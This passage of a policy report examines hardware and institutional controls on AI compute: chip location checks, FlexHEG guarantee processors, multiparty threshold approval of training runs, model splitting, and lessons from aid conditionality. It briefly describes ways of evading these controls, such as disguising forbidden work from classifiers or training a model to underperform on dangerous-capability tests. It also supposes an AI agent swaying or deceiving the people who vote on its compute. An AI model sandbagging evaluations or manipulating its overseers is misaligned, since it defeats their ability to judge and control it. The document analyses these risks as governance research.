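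The chip does not enforce this condition. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its main leverage is probably that companies want to buy more chips. Cloud companies in South-east Asia reportedly have to enrol before they can become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A company that has bought its final batch through a reseller has little reason to comply.

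Chinese officials are suspicious even of this weak form of control. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Nvidia can point out that customers install the software themselves, can read its code and cannot be shut down through it. But for the same reasons, the software cannot stop a smuggler.

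*The Closing Window* (2026) would resolve this in favour of control. It proposes that governments require new chips to have always-on, tamper-resistant location checks and to work only if they can prove their location. This combines a location check with a licence, so it would need the hardware that offline licensing still lacks. It would also give the Chinese regulator a much better reason to object.

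### FlexHEG: a second processor inside a sealed box

Each of the three mechanisms described so far enforces one kind of rule. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) device is meant to enforce many kinds and take on new ones after it is sold. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, even by sophisticated physical tampering. It also required that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

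*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency. The design puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read and control. The guarantee processor can then enforce a rule without relying on the AI chip's own records.

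Guarantee processors might, for example, enforce a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Each processor counts the operations on its own chip. When that chip sends results to another, its processor attaches the count. The receiving processor adds the count to its own record, with an identifier for each source so that it counts nothing twice. If the total for a model reaches the limit, the processors stop the training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a record covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes.

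A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping training early, copying out the partly trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect large amounts of outside data before the system accepts them, or that the system delay accepting them. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10^27 this way.

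The same equipment could check a chip's location, require a licence for large jobs or let a model run only on approved devices. None of this would reveal the model, because the guarantee processor can sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations" without disclosing the details. The data centre's owner and a foreign government could both rely on the statement if they trust the processor, so Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open for anyone to inspect and its manufacture to satisfy all sides.

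Rules about purpose remain difficult to enforce. The guarantee processor can monitor every calculation, but training a medical model may involve much the same calculations as training a weapons model. Petrie and Aarne consider using software that classifies the work from its patterns, or an AI model that reviews the records inside the secure hardware. They expect some false alarms, and they accept that people who know how a classifier works could gradually disguise forbidden work until it passes. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities has a similar problem, because a developer might train the model to do badly on the test.

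#### The enclosure

The enclosure protects all this from an owner who has the tools and time to tamper with it. A simple version shows visible damage if someone opens it, which is enough when inspectors visit regularly and the owner fears being caught. It does not restrain a government that has decided to leave a treaty and doesn't care about being caught. For that case, Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that uses sensors to detect a break-in, then erases the secret keys and permanently disables the chip.

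Nvidia's worry about hackers also applies to such a self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and colleagues would keep it entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A false alarm could still destroy a working chip, so false alarms would have to be very rare.

Sealed computers of this kind exist, but they are small devices for handling cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest US government security rating. An AI chip is much harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the seal. Technicians also need to replace failed parts. One enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but a single break-in would expose many chips.

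Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably break the best current enclosures, and that early versions may have to compromise on security. That falls short of the 2024 memo's first requirement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a lower standard, the one nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering only has to leave evidence. This standard is more realistic for verifying a treaty between states that want it to last, but it gives up the claim that the chip itself can make an unwilling owner follow the rules.

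#### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only as a signed firmware update. The signature could come from the chip's owner, a regulator or a required number of governments. The processor could block the chip unless it received an update regularly, for example every three months, so that an owner could not keep old rules by ignoring new ones. An authorised update could change that interval.

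Updates let the rules keep pace with AI, but buyers can't know which rules will apply to them in two years. An open design lets buyers confirm that the processor has no hidden functions, but they still can't know how the people who hold the signing keys will use the powers the design openly gives them.

#### Cost and timing

Petrie and Aarne consider it acceptable to add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation requires it and 20 per cent if senior leaders are committed to it. For a $5 billion data centre, 1 to 2 per cent is $50 million to $100 million. These percentages are rough targets for the designers, and the real cost is unknown. So is the effect on speed, which could matter more because everything the chip sends or receives has to pass through the interlock.

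They estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add the hardware to its leading chips. Older chips would then remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the beginning of 2027, FlexHEG chips would displace the others between late 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar range for chips that securely count their own operations, with 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread widely.

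The designers had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. New chip designs can no longer meet that date. A faster option is to put a guarantee processor in a replacement network card. Network cards already handle the traffic between servers and can encrypt it. Third parties could make the new card without redesigning the AI chip, though an owner might find it easier to separate the card from the chip than to remove a built-in processor. One existing FlexHEG prototype only measures power use, so it is far from being able to control a training run.

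Manufacturers have little commercial reason to develop these controls quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government help pay for the research (CNAS, 2024). It also proposes that the Commerce Department publish a list of security features, then exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. A company that added the features could sell in markets that its competitors might lose.

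### Chips already sold

None of this hardware helps with the millions of chips that owners already have. A firmware update could add location checks or a simple licence to some of them, but the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it.

Part of the problem shrinks with time because, if Petrie and Aarne's estimate is right, a chip loses most of its value for the largest training runs within about four years of its successor's release. It can still run finished models for much longer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware. An owner could therefore use old, unregistered chips alongside new, registered ones to exceed a limit that the registered chips alone would not exceed.

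Governments can check some of the old chips in simpler ways. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that the US export-control agency pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Owners would lose little, because data centres routinely replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056 chips. The agency would first need a register of who owns which chip, and it could ask only for chips it knew about.

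Governments can also keep the stock of untracked chips from growing. *The Closing Window* recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, so that new chips stay in a small number of large data centres.

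## The case for requiring several parties to approve

Under offline licensing, whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run. A rental contract gives the cloud company similar power. Several researchers argue that no single party, including the cloud company, should hold this power over the largest uses of compute.

Any party that could approve the use of compute alone would have a reason to decide badly. A cloud company earns money by approving requests. A developer keeps most of the profit from a risky training run, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Governments pose a risk too. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) list heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI companies, as the people most likely to seize power with advanced AI. They fear that a few people could gain sole access to systems that plan, hack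 and design weapons better than any human expert. They recommend contracts between governments and AI companies that let either side veto especially dangerous projects. If a country merged its AI development into one national project, they would want several senior officials, or even the legislature, to approve the highest-stakes decisions.

Requiring several parties to approve also guards against honest mistakes. Suppose ten organisations could each train a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If each also needs approval from a second party with the same independent error rate, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent.

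### From a shared off-switch to a shared start switch

An early version of the idea appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* by Critch and Krueger (2020), a survey of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction. Under what they call "shareable execution control", each stakeholder controls some aspect of how a system runs. In their example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha offers Beta some control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's. The two institutes can make this trade without agreeing on which of them is more careful. The simplest technical version is a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords.

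Critch and Krueger also discuss who should be able to stop a running system. Requiring everyone's consent for a shutdown can let one reckless stakeholder keep the system going. But if any stakeholder can order a shutdown alone, shutdowns may be so frequent that the system is no longer worth sharing. A malicious stakeholder could also threaten to switch off a system that society depends on. They would give this power only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and make it revocable.

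Sastry and colleagues suggest modifying AI chips and their software so that a training run can start only after all the required parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. The parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, called permissive action links. A start switch has an advantage over an off-switch because the run doesn't happen if the parties do nothing, so nobody has to notice the danger in time.

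The paper presents multiparty control as a speculative idea that only extreme risks might justify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) likewise gives it the paper's lowest rating for feasibility. It found no prototype and no settled answers on how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one of them fails to respond, or how much delay the process would add. Many of these are institutional problems that better chips would not solve.

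### Signatures that need a quorum

A single licensor signs with one secret key. With a threshold signature, the signers split that key into *n* shares, and any *t* of them can use their shares to produce one valid signature, as *FedPoP* (2025) explains.

In a four-of-five scheme, each of five approvers keeps one share of the signing key. An approver who agrees to a proposal uses that share to compute a partial signature, and a program combines any four partial signatures into a full one. Modern versions never assemble the whole key in one place, even during signing, according to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026). Three dishonest approvers who pooled their shares would learn nothing useful about the key. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature, however many approvers there are.

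Each approver can instead sign with a separate key, and the machine can count the signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a scheme with three simulated signers, running 1,000 trials in each of seven scenarios. The software rejected every attempt that had too few signatures and caught attempts to count one signer's key twice. These results confirm that the software counts correctly, but a test with simulated signers cannot show whether real approvers decide independently.

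A threshold signature hides which members of the group signed, while separate signatures record who approved. Hiding the signers protects them from pressure, but it would also let someone who helped to authorise a disastrous run deny it. For decisions about very large training runs, the record is probably more important than the secrecy.

A quorum is also more robust than requiring every party to sign. If four of five approvers must sign, work can continue when one loses a key, and a thief would still have to steal four keys.

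### One approval from start to finish

Nobody has run a full approval process of this kind, but the proposals can be combined into a fairly clear sequence of steps. Suppose a developer wants to use 10,000 chips for 30 days. The five approvers are the company that owns the chips, a regulator, an independent auditor and two partner governments, and four of them must agree.

1. **Proposal.** The developer states the number of chips, the hours, the total operations and the purpose. It also submits a fingerprint of its training program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
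2. **Disclosure.** The approvers receive evidence about the run, such as safety plans and a description of the training data.
3. **Vote.** Each approver answers by a deadline. The rules have to say what silence means. If it counts as refusal, a slow approver can block work by accident. If it counts as consent, runs may pass that nobody has read about.
4. **Signature.** Four approvers sign a licence that names the chips, the fingerprint, an allowance of compute and an expiry date.
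5. **Metered release.** The chips check the licence and count down the allowance as they work.
6. **Renewal.** The approvers compare what happened with the proposal and decide whether to sign another allowance. If they don't, the chips stop.

The meter needs a quantity that the chip can count reliably. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports an argument for counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are fairly easy to track, hard to tamper with and a good guide to the number of operations. Counting several quantities at once, such as cycles and data passed between chips, would make cheating even harder.

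Steps 4 to 6 depend on offline licensing, which today's chips lack. Checking the program's fingerprint would also require something like FlexHEG. A cloud company could build a rough version into the software that assigns jobs to its machines, but its engineers could bypass the check, so the other approvers would have to trust one of the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### A year, a month or a single run

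Approvers can make one large decision or many small ones. For a developer with 10,000 chips, at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the choice looks like this:

| Unit of approval | Size | What the approvers see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 87.6 million chip-hours, $240 million | A plan and a total | Next year's compute |
| Monthly tranche | 7.2 million chip-hours, $20 million | Last month's work and next month's plan | Next month's compute |
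| Single run | Depends on the model | The program, data and purpose of one model | That run, before it starts |

A yearly budget takes the least work to approve, but it gives the approvers the least control. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a single vote would allow the developer to perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The developer could use them all to train one very large model that wasn't in the plan, and the approvers might find out only when it requested the next year's budget.

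With monthly tranches, misuse can continue for at most a month before the approvers can act. If they refuse a tranche, a compliant developer doesn't have to lose its work, because developers routinely save partly trained models and can resume training later. For the same reason, a developer that has broken the rules also keeps whatever it has trained so far.

Approvers can block a particular purpose only if they approve each run separately. They would then have to define what counts as one run. A developer could describe one large run as two smaller ones, or train a model in a small run and then improve it in later steps. Developers also run many small experiments, too many for approvers to consider each one.

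A threshold would spare them that, though people disagree widely on where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. One would require licensing or monitoring above 10^22 operations and ban runs above 10^24. Another would only ban runs above 10^25. The other two would start regulating at 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27. If the developer spent its whole month on one model, it would use 1.04 × 10^25 operations. That run would be illegal under the first two proposals and need permission or monitoring under the last two.

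The most workable arrangement is probably to use tranches for ordinary work and require separate approval for any run above the threshold. The tranches would also limit how much a developer could do by splitting a large run into small ones.

### Joint control of money

Partners who share money can get some of the same protection with existing tools. They can open a bank account that requires two signatures for each payment. Their partnership agreement can require all the partners' joint approval for certain decisions, such as the annual budget or any purchase above a fixed sum. A donor can also pay a grant in instalments, releasing each one only after the recipient has met the conditions of the last.

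These tools require the same choice between unanimity and a quorum. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) uses the example of employees who must sign off on a large purchase. If any of several groups of employees can supply the required signatures, no single employee can block the purchase.

Sastry and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. Rival governments could raise their contributions in stages, each in response to the others, and hold back if they became worried about safety. Larger contributions would make it less likely that a member was hiding a project of similar size. This would reassure the members only if the contributions strained their budgets, because a government that could easily afford two laboratories might secretly have a second one.

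Joint control of money ends once the money is spent. If the partners buy chips, the chips can run for years without another payment that anyone could refuse. A partner who wants a say over each use therefore needs a right over the machines, either written into the contract with the cloud company or built into the chips. Financial controls, however, cover salaries, data and electricity as well as compute, and banks and courts already enforce them.

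### How many have to agree

The voting rule strongly affects whether a sound proposal passes. Suppose each of five parties independently approves such a proposal with probability 0.9. The chance that all five approve is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. If four approvals are enough, the proposal also passes when any one of the five refuses alone. This adds 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1, or 33 percentage points, for a total of 92 per cent.

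Now suppose each party has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous proposal. The same calculation gives the third column of the table. The last column shows how often a sound project would win all twelve monthly votes in a year.

| Votes needed | Sound proposals that pass | Dangerous proposals that pass | Sound projects that pass twelve votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
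| Four of five | 92% | 3% | 36% |
| Three of five | 99% | 16% | 90% |

Requiring all five parties to approve almost never lets a dangerous proposal through, but it blocks 40% of sound ones. Requiring four of the five seems a much better tradeoff for a single decision, but over twelve monthly votes, even that rule stops most sound projects at some point.

All of this assumes that the parties decide independently, which is a strong assumption. They read the same documents, consult the same few experts and talk to one another, and allied governments often vote together. If all five follow the auditor, every rule in the table passes 90 per cent of sound proposals and 30 per cent of dangerous ones, and five approvers give no more protection than one. Votes also depend on earlier votes. A party that approved a project in January will probably approve it in February, so the figures for twelve votes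 are too pessimistic.

An approver who knows that a project needs its vote can also refuse a proposal it considers safe in order to get something in return. When approval must be unanimous, every approver always has this leverage. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that although joint approval spreads power by restraining lone actors, it also concentrates power in everyone who holds a veto. They note that vetoes have blocked desirable projects in other fields.

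#### What happens when they cannot agree

A veto preserves the default, so its effect depends on what the default is. When approvers vote on a training run, the run doesn't start by default, so the most cautious party sets the limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers votes on the rules inside FlexHEG chips, where the old rules stay in force by default. If every state must agree to a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant state sets the limit. Adding approvers would therefore make training runs harder to start when the vote is on runs, and harder to restrict when the vote is on rules.

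If the chips need regular updates to keep working, they would all lock down if the approvers could not agree on new rules in time. Any single approver could then threaten to block agreement unless the others met its demands. The paper's basic design therefore lets a majority of approvers extend the current rules while talks continue.

Majority extension also has weaknesses. With only three approvers, two could jointly refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If a few signatures were enough, some governments could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to prove that someone signed an update but very hard to prove that nobody did. A possible remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and cannot issue two conflicting approvals, though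 the details still need research.

The number of signatures required can also protect chip owners. If a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running, the chip stops only if all of them refuse. This would partly answer the objection that one foreign government could switch off another country's data centres.

Each major state would probably insist on a veto over the rules, because the others could otherwise outvote it and, for instance, slow down the type of chip it uses most. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers keeping the veto over the whole industry, on the grounds that AI development might affect everyone's survival and so should require the consent of every major party. Such a veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips for research, not those that run existing services.

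### What the approvers have to be told

Approvers need to know something about a training run to judge whether it should go ahead. But the developer may regard its training method as its most valuable secret, and the approvers may include its competitors or a rival government. Sastry and colleagues conclude that someone would have to choose very carefully what information the approvers see.

One suggestion is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might prove to the approvers that its program will use fewer than 10^25 operations, or that its training data contains none of the files on a prohibited list, without showing them the program or the data. If the licence contained the program's fingerprint, the developer could not prove something about one program and then run another.

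These proofs require too much computation for large training runs, according to earlier work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Shavit proposed that the two sides set up a neutral computer cluster that both trust, which would take in the developer's secrets and release only the result of the check. Secure areas inside ordinary chips could do a similar job, but as of April 2026 they did not yet work across the many chips of a training run, and researchers had repeatedly broken Intel's older versions.

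Even a perfect proof that was easy to produce could not show what a run is for, so the approvers would still need a person to look at the work. Five approvers would protect no better than one under the obvious compromise, in which an auditor sees everything and tells them only the conclusion, because all five votes would then rest on one opinion.

### Splitting the model

A joint licence controls the chips during training, but the developer can run the finished model on other machines. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to extend joint control to the model itself.

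A neural network processes data in a series of layers. One scheme gives the first layer to one party and the rest to another. At every training step, the first party runs the data through its layer and sends the results to the second, which finishes the calculation and sends back corrections. Using the trained model also requires both parties, so each can veto training and use without any special chips.

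Encryption can achieve this more securely, but it requires far more computation. Martic and colleagues put the extra computation at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation. Splitting adds very little computation, but its security depends on how hard it is for one party to rebuild the missing part.

To measure this, they trained several networks, erased one part of each and retrained it, assuming that the cheating party had all the training data. Two image-recognition networks needed about 40 per cent of the original training computation to regain their full performance. Recovering slightly less than full performance was often much faster. Programs trained to play games were harder to restore because, once damaged, they played too poorly to produce useful experience. Restoring them became much easier when the researchers supplied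 saved experience from the original program.

For a model that cost $20 million to train, 40 per cent is $8 million, which might deter a university but would matter little to a large company. The figure is an upper limit on what a cheat would have to spend, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few ways of retraining and expected that faster ones exist. Their networks were tiny by today's standards, so the percentage for a modern language model could be very different.

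### Letting contributions decide how much compute to release

The schemes so far give votes to a few institutions. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a mathematical model in which everyone with a stake in an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, helps decide how much compute it gets. People contribute to one fund if they want the agent to run and to another if they want it to stop. They pay in a separate currency, so their contributions don't buy compute directly.

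The design counts broad support more heavily than large sums. For each side, it takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots and squares the total:

effective support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

Suppose five supporters contribute 4 units each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters have spent less in total (20 units), but their effective support is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the opponent's is 6² = 36, so the supporters lead by 64.

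One period then runs as follows:

1. Outside experts certify a safety ceiling, the most compute that the agent may ever receive. The company that runs the agent deposits a bond.
2. People contribute to either side until a deadline.
3. The agent may run if it is within its certified safety limits, if its effective support reaches a minimum and if its lead is large enough. It needs a larger lead to start than to continue, so that small shifts in opinion don't keep switching it on and off.
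4. If it passes, the chips receive a signed licence with an allowance of compute. The allowance grows with the lead but cannot exceed the ceiling.
5. The chips meter the work and stop when the allowance runs out or the licence expires.
6. If the agent has harmed people who opposed it, they receive the bond. A new period begins, and the agent needs fresh approval.

If the agent fails the vote, contributors get their money back, with a bonus for those who paid early. Anyone can object under this system, but no contributor has a veto. The safety ceiling protects against very dangerous uses, and no amount of support can raise it.

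The formula works only if each contributor is a different person. If the opponent in the example posed as nine people and contributed 4 units under each name, the opposition would score (9 × 2)² = 324 and win. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. Whoever holds the licence-signing key could also ignore the vote, so they suggest dividing the key among representatives, giving it to a regulator or placing it in escrow. Deciding whether the agent has caused harm also requires a trusted human process, because the chips can record only what ran and how much compute it used.

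Chandra and colleagues prove that authorisation follows the breadth and strength of support, though the proof assumes participants know how much the outcome matters to one another. They have not tested the design on real people, and they recommend it only for agents that serve a definite community and can do only reversible harm, such as one that manages a shared scientific computer. They rule it out for weapons and general-purpose chatbots, so the design would not settle who approves the largest training runs.

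The problem they consider deepest is that an AI agent might influence the people who vote on it. It could persuade them directly, create the appearance of popular support, or behave especially well while its reputation is forming. They offer partial defences, such as basing bond payouts on verified harm rather than public opinion, but no solution.

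## The case against conditions

Cloud contracts, licensed chips and joint approval all give somebody the power to refuse compute. Sceptics doubt that whoever has this power will use it. Their main evidence comes from development aid, where donors have attached conditions to money for more than forty years. Donors often knew that a government had broken its promises but usually paid anyway.

### Money in exchange for reform

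Before the 1980s, most aid paid for projects such as roads and dams. Donors then concluded that bad economic policies held poor countries back more than a lack of money did. The World Bank and others began lending to governments that promised reforms, such as lowering trade barriers or selling state companies. A typical World Bank loan of this kind, called a structural adjustment loan, had about 45 conditions. The Bank paid out the loan in installments, and many of the conditions applied to a particular installment.

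The results disappointed the lenders themselves. In *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality* (2001), Paul Collier, then a research director at the World Bank, concluded that conditions had largely failed to change policy. Where policy did change, governments had chosen to change it. Kenya's government promised the same agricultural reform five times in 15 years in return for money from the Bank. The Bank also approved four loans to Zambia worth $212 million during the 1980s. Its evaluators later rated three of the programmes as failures, but the Bank had cancelled less than 2 per cent of the money, according to *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000).

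Zambia was typical. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 such programmes and found no correlation between the share of the promised money that a government received and whether it carried out the promised reforms. Marr, Killick and Gunatilaka (1998), in *Aid and the political economy of policy change*, add that lenders and governments seldom agreed on conditions as partners. They argue that conditions tended to be coercive and that this harmed development.

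### Why donors pay anyway

A threat is time-inconsistent if the person who makes it will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. Suppose a donor offers to pay for clinics if a government abolishes a wasteful fuel subsidy. The donor values the clinics and the reform together at 10, the clinics alone at 6, and having neither at 0. The government values the clinics at 5 and the support it would lose by abolishing the subsidy at 2.

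If the government believed the threat, it would abolish the subsidy and come out 3 ahead. But it can predict that if it keeps the subsidy, the donor will have to choose between clinics without reform, worth 6, and nothing. The donor will pay for the clinics, and the government will get the full 5. The threat is empty because the donor cares about the people who need the clinics, so a more compassionate donor is easier to exploit.

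The people who run aid agencies have further reasons to pay. Voters can't see what aid achieves abroad, so politicians point to the size of the aid budget, and an agency that underspends may get less the next year. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) describes the effects at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where many country departments made as much as 40 per cent of the year's payments in the last two months of the budget year. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed said promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. By the time officials decide whether to pay, someone else has usually assigned the money to a particular country, so they can't send it anywhere better.

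Lenders also want to recover their old loans, and a government that loses its new loan is less likely to repay the last one. Collier cites evidence that payments to a country depended more on its debts than on whether it met its conditions.

Recipients also have a time-inconsistency problem. A government that dislikes a reform has little reason to keep it once the money has arrived. Kenya, for example, could get money for the same reform five times because it kept reversing it. A government that likes a reform usually doesn't need the money to adopt it.

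Better monitoring would not have solved these problems. The World Bank noticed when programmes were going wrong and assigned more staff to them, but it still paid.

### What predicted success

Dollar and Svensson tested whether the World Bank could have made its programmes more likely to succeed by working harder. They started with 272 adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and had enough political data to analyse 220 programmes in 67 countries. The Bank's evaluation department, which is independent of the managers who approve loans, had rated each programme a success or a failure. Dollar and Svensson also had nearly complete data on what the Bank did for 182 of the loans.

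| Averages for 182 loans | 117 successes | 65 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff-weeks spent on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |

The number of conditions and the size of the loan made almost no difference to whether a programme succeeded. Failed programmes got nearly 50 per cent more supervision, probably because the Bank sends more staff to programmes in trouble. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson predicted the staff time for each loan from facts such as the country's region, income and population. These facts influence how the Bank assigns its staff but have no clear relationship with success once a country's politics are taken into account. Dollar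 and Svensson found no relationship between predicted staff time and success, for either preparation or supervision.

Domestic politics did predict success. Reforms succeeded more often under elected and stable governments, and less often where ethnic divisions were deep or the incumbent had been in power for many years. The model gives a recently elected government a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 65 per cent for an authoritarian leader who has ruled for 13 years. Dollar and Svensson conclude that donors should look for governments that already want to reform, because donors cannot create such governments.

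This seriously weakens the idea that donors only needed more conditions or more supervisors, but the evidence has limits. The political facts alone were enough to classify 75 per cent of programmes correctly, a modest improvement on the roughly 64 per cent that someone would get right by always predicting success. The estimates for staff time are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from careful preparation. Most importantly, every programme in the sample had a loan, so the data can't show whether governments would have reformed less without one. Dollar and Svensson acknowledge this, and suggest that a loan may help sincere reformers bind themselves to their plans.

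### Where conditions have worked

Lenders do sometimes carry out their threats. *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality* (Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza, 2023), a review of twenty years of research, reports that compliance problems ended two-thirds of the loans that the International Monetary Fund approved between 1980 and 2015, though a country whose programme failed could still get a new one. The review also cites studies by Christopher Kilby in which World Bank payments followed the quality of a country's economic policy, unless that country voted with the United States at the United Nations. Kilby's findings are hard to reconcile with Svensson's result, and they suggest that the Bank could be strict with governments that had no powerful allies.

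Donors also have more influence over recipients with few alternatives. European Union sanctions over human rights and democracy worked better in countries that depended on aid. The growth of Chinese aid has weakened this influence. One study in the review estimates that a rise of one percentage point in Chinese aid leads the World Bank to attach 15 per cent fewer conditions to its loans.

Conditions can be useful to a government that already wants to act. Interviews in small island states suggest that some governments accept conditions so that they can blame donors for reforms they favour but consider politically risky. Collier reports on a study of ten reform programmes in which no offer of aid started a lasting reform. Once a government was committed, though, two or three conditions of its own choosing helped it show its civil service what mattered most. Morrissey (2002) accepts in *Recipient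 Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality* that conditions can't make an unwilling government sustain a reform, but argues that aid has still had a good influence on policy.

### Paying for results

Donors who can't bring themselves to withhold promised money could stop promising it. In *Redesigning Conditionality*, Collier, Guillaumont, Guillaumont and Gunning (1997) proposed that donors base each round of aid on a few major past outcomes, such as economic growth, adjusted for influences outside the government's control. The government could choose its own policies, so donors would no longer have to negotiate and check dozens of conditions.

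Since the 2000s, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, has rewarded countries for measurable progress in governance. According to research that Guillaumont and colleagues describe, this did more to encourage reform than paying countries for promises. But the effect faded over time and appeared mostly in countries that already had little corruption. The agency also found it as hard as other donors did to stop paying when a country's results got worse. A country with bad results still has poor people, so the donor is tempted to keep paying at the next round.

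Dijkstra (2023), in *Payment by Results in Aid*, finds mixed evidence across many such schemes, along with real risks and costs. Schemes that explicitly targeted poor and vulnerable groups often made services fairer, while those that did not often made them less fair. The schemes also work better if recipients believe the donor will withhold payment, but recipients' doubt about this is the problem the schemes were supposed to solve.

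Recipients often can't afford to do the work before they are paid. In *Results-Based Financing Peer Analysis*, Kükenshöner and Thoma (2023) surveyed funders and found that most require independent verification of results. Advance payments were also common, and multilateral development banks advanced up to 25 per cent of their financing. A donor can lose its advance if the recipient doesn't achieve the results.

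### Competing for a common pool

Svensson proposes instead that the donor promise a total sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. In the earlier example, the donor gave in because withholding the money left it with nothing. Suppose it could spend the same money on a second country that had reformed, and get a benefit worth 8. It would then prefer to move the money, and the first government would have to take the threat seriously.

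Competition also gives the donor better information. If every country in the group does badly in the same year, a shared shock such as a fall in commodity prices is probably responsible. If only one does badly, a shared shock is a less convincing explanation.

The countries could defeat the scheme by agreeing that none of them will reform. Svensson assumes that they don't cooperate, and recommends more research on the point. He also expects resistance from managers in aid agencies, who would lose some discretion and have to make harder choices. Candel-Sánchez (2014), in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, instead proposes payments to the donor country that depend on the policies the recipient adopts, which would give the donor a financial reason to enforce its conditions. Whoever ran this system would need the firmness that donors lack.

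### What recipients object to

Many recipients think conditions are wrong even when they work. *What Should Be Done about Conditionality?* (Boussichas, Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2024) traces the main complaint to the assumption that donors know better than a country's own government what it should do. Governments tolerate this assumption less now that their own officials have more expertise. Collier tells of an African head of state who grew so annoyed with donors' complaints about political rights that he threatened to reverse his country's economic reforms. The threat made sense only because both sides saw the reforms as belonging to the donors.

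When a government carries out reforms under pressure, investors can't tell whether it believes in them or will drop them once the aid stops. Outsiders would have similar doubts about an AI developer that followed a safety rule while its access to compute depended on doing so.

Conditions can also change after the recipient comes to depend on the supply. Boussichas and colleagues describe conditions that mostly go unenforced until a government crosses some undefined line and donors suspend cooperation altogether. Donors have been stricter with small countries than with large emerging ones. An election in the donor country can also change the terms. China attaches fewer open conditions to its loans, but Guillaumont and colleagues cite a study of about a hundred of its loan contracts, which found that many let the lender cancel the loan or demand early repayment.

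Buyers of compute have experienced a mild form of this with Nvidia's monitoring software, which some of them may no longer decline. A change to the rules on FlexHEG chips could do more damage, because by then a country might have built its hospitals' or banks' systems on those chips.

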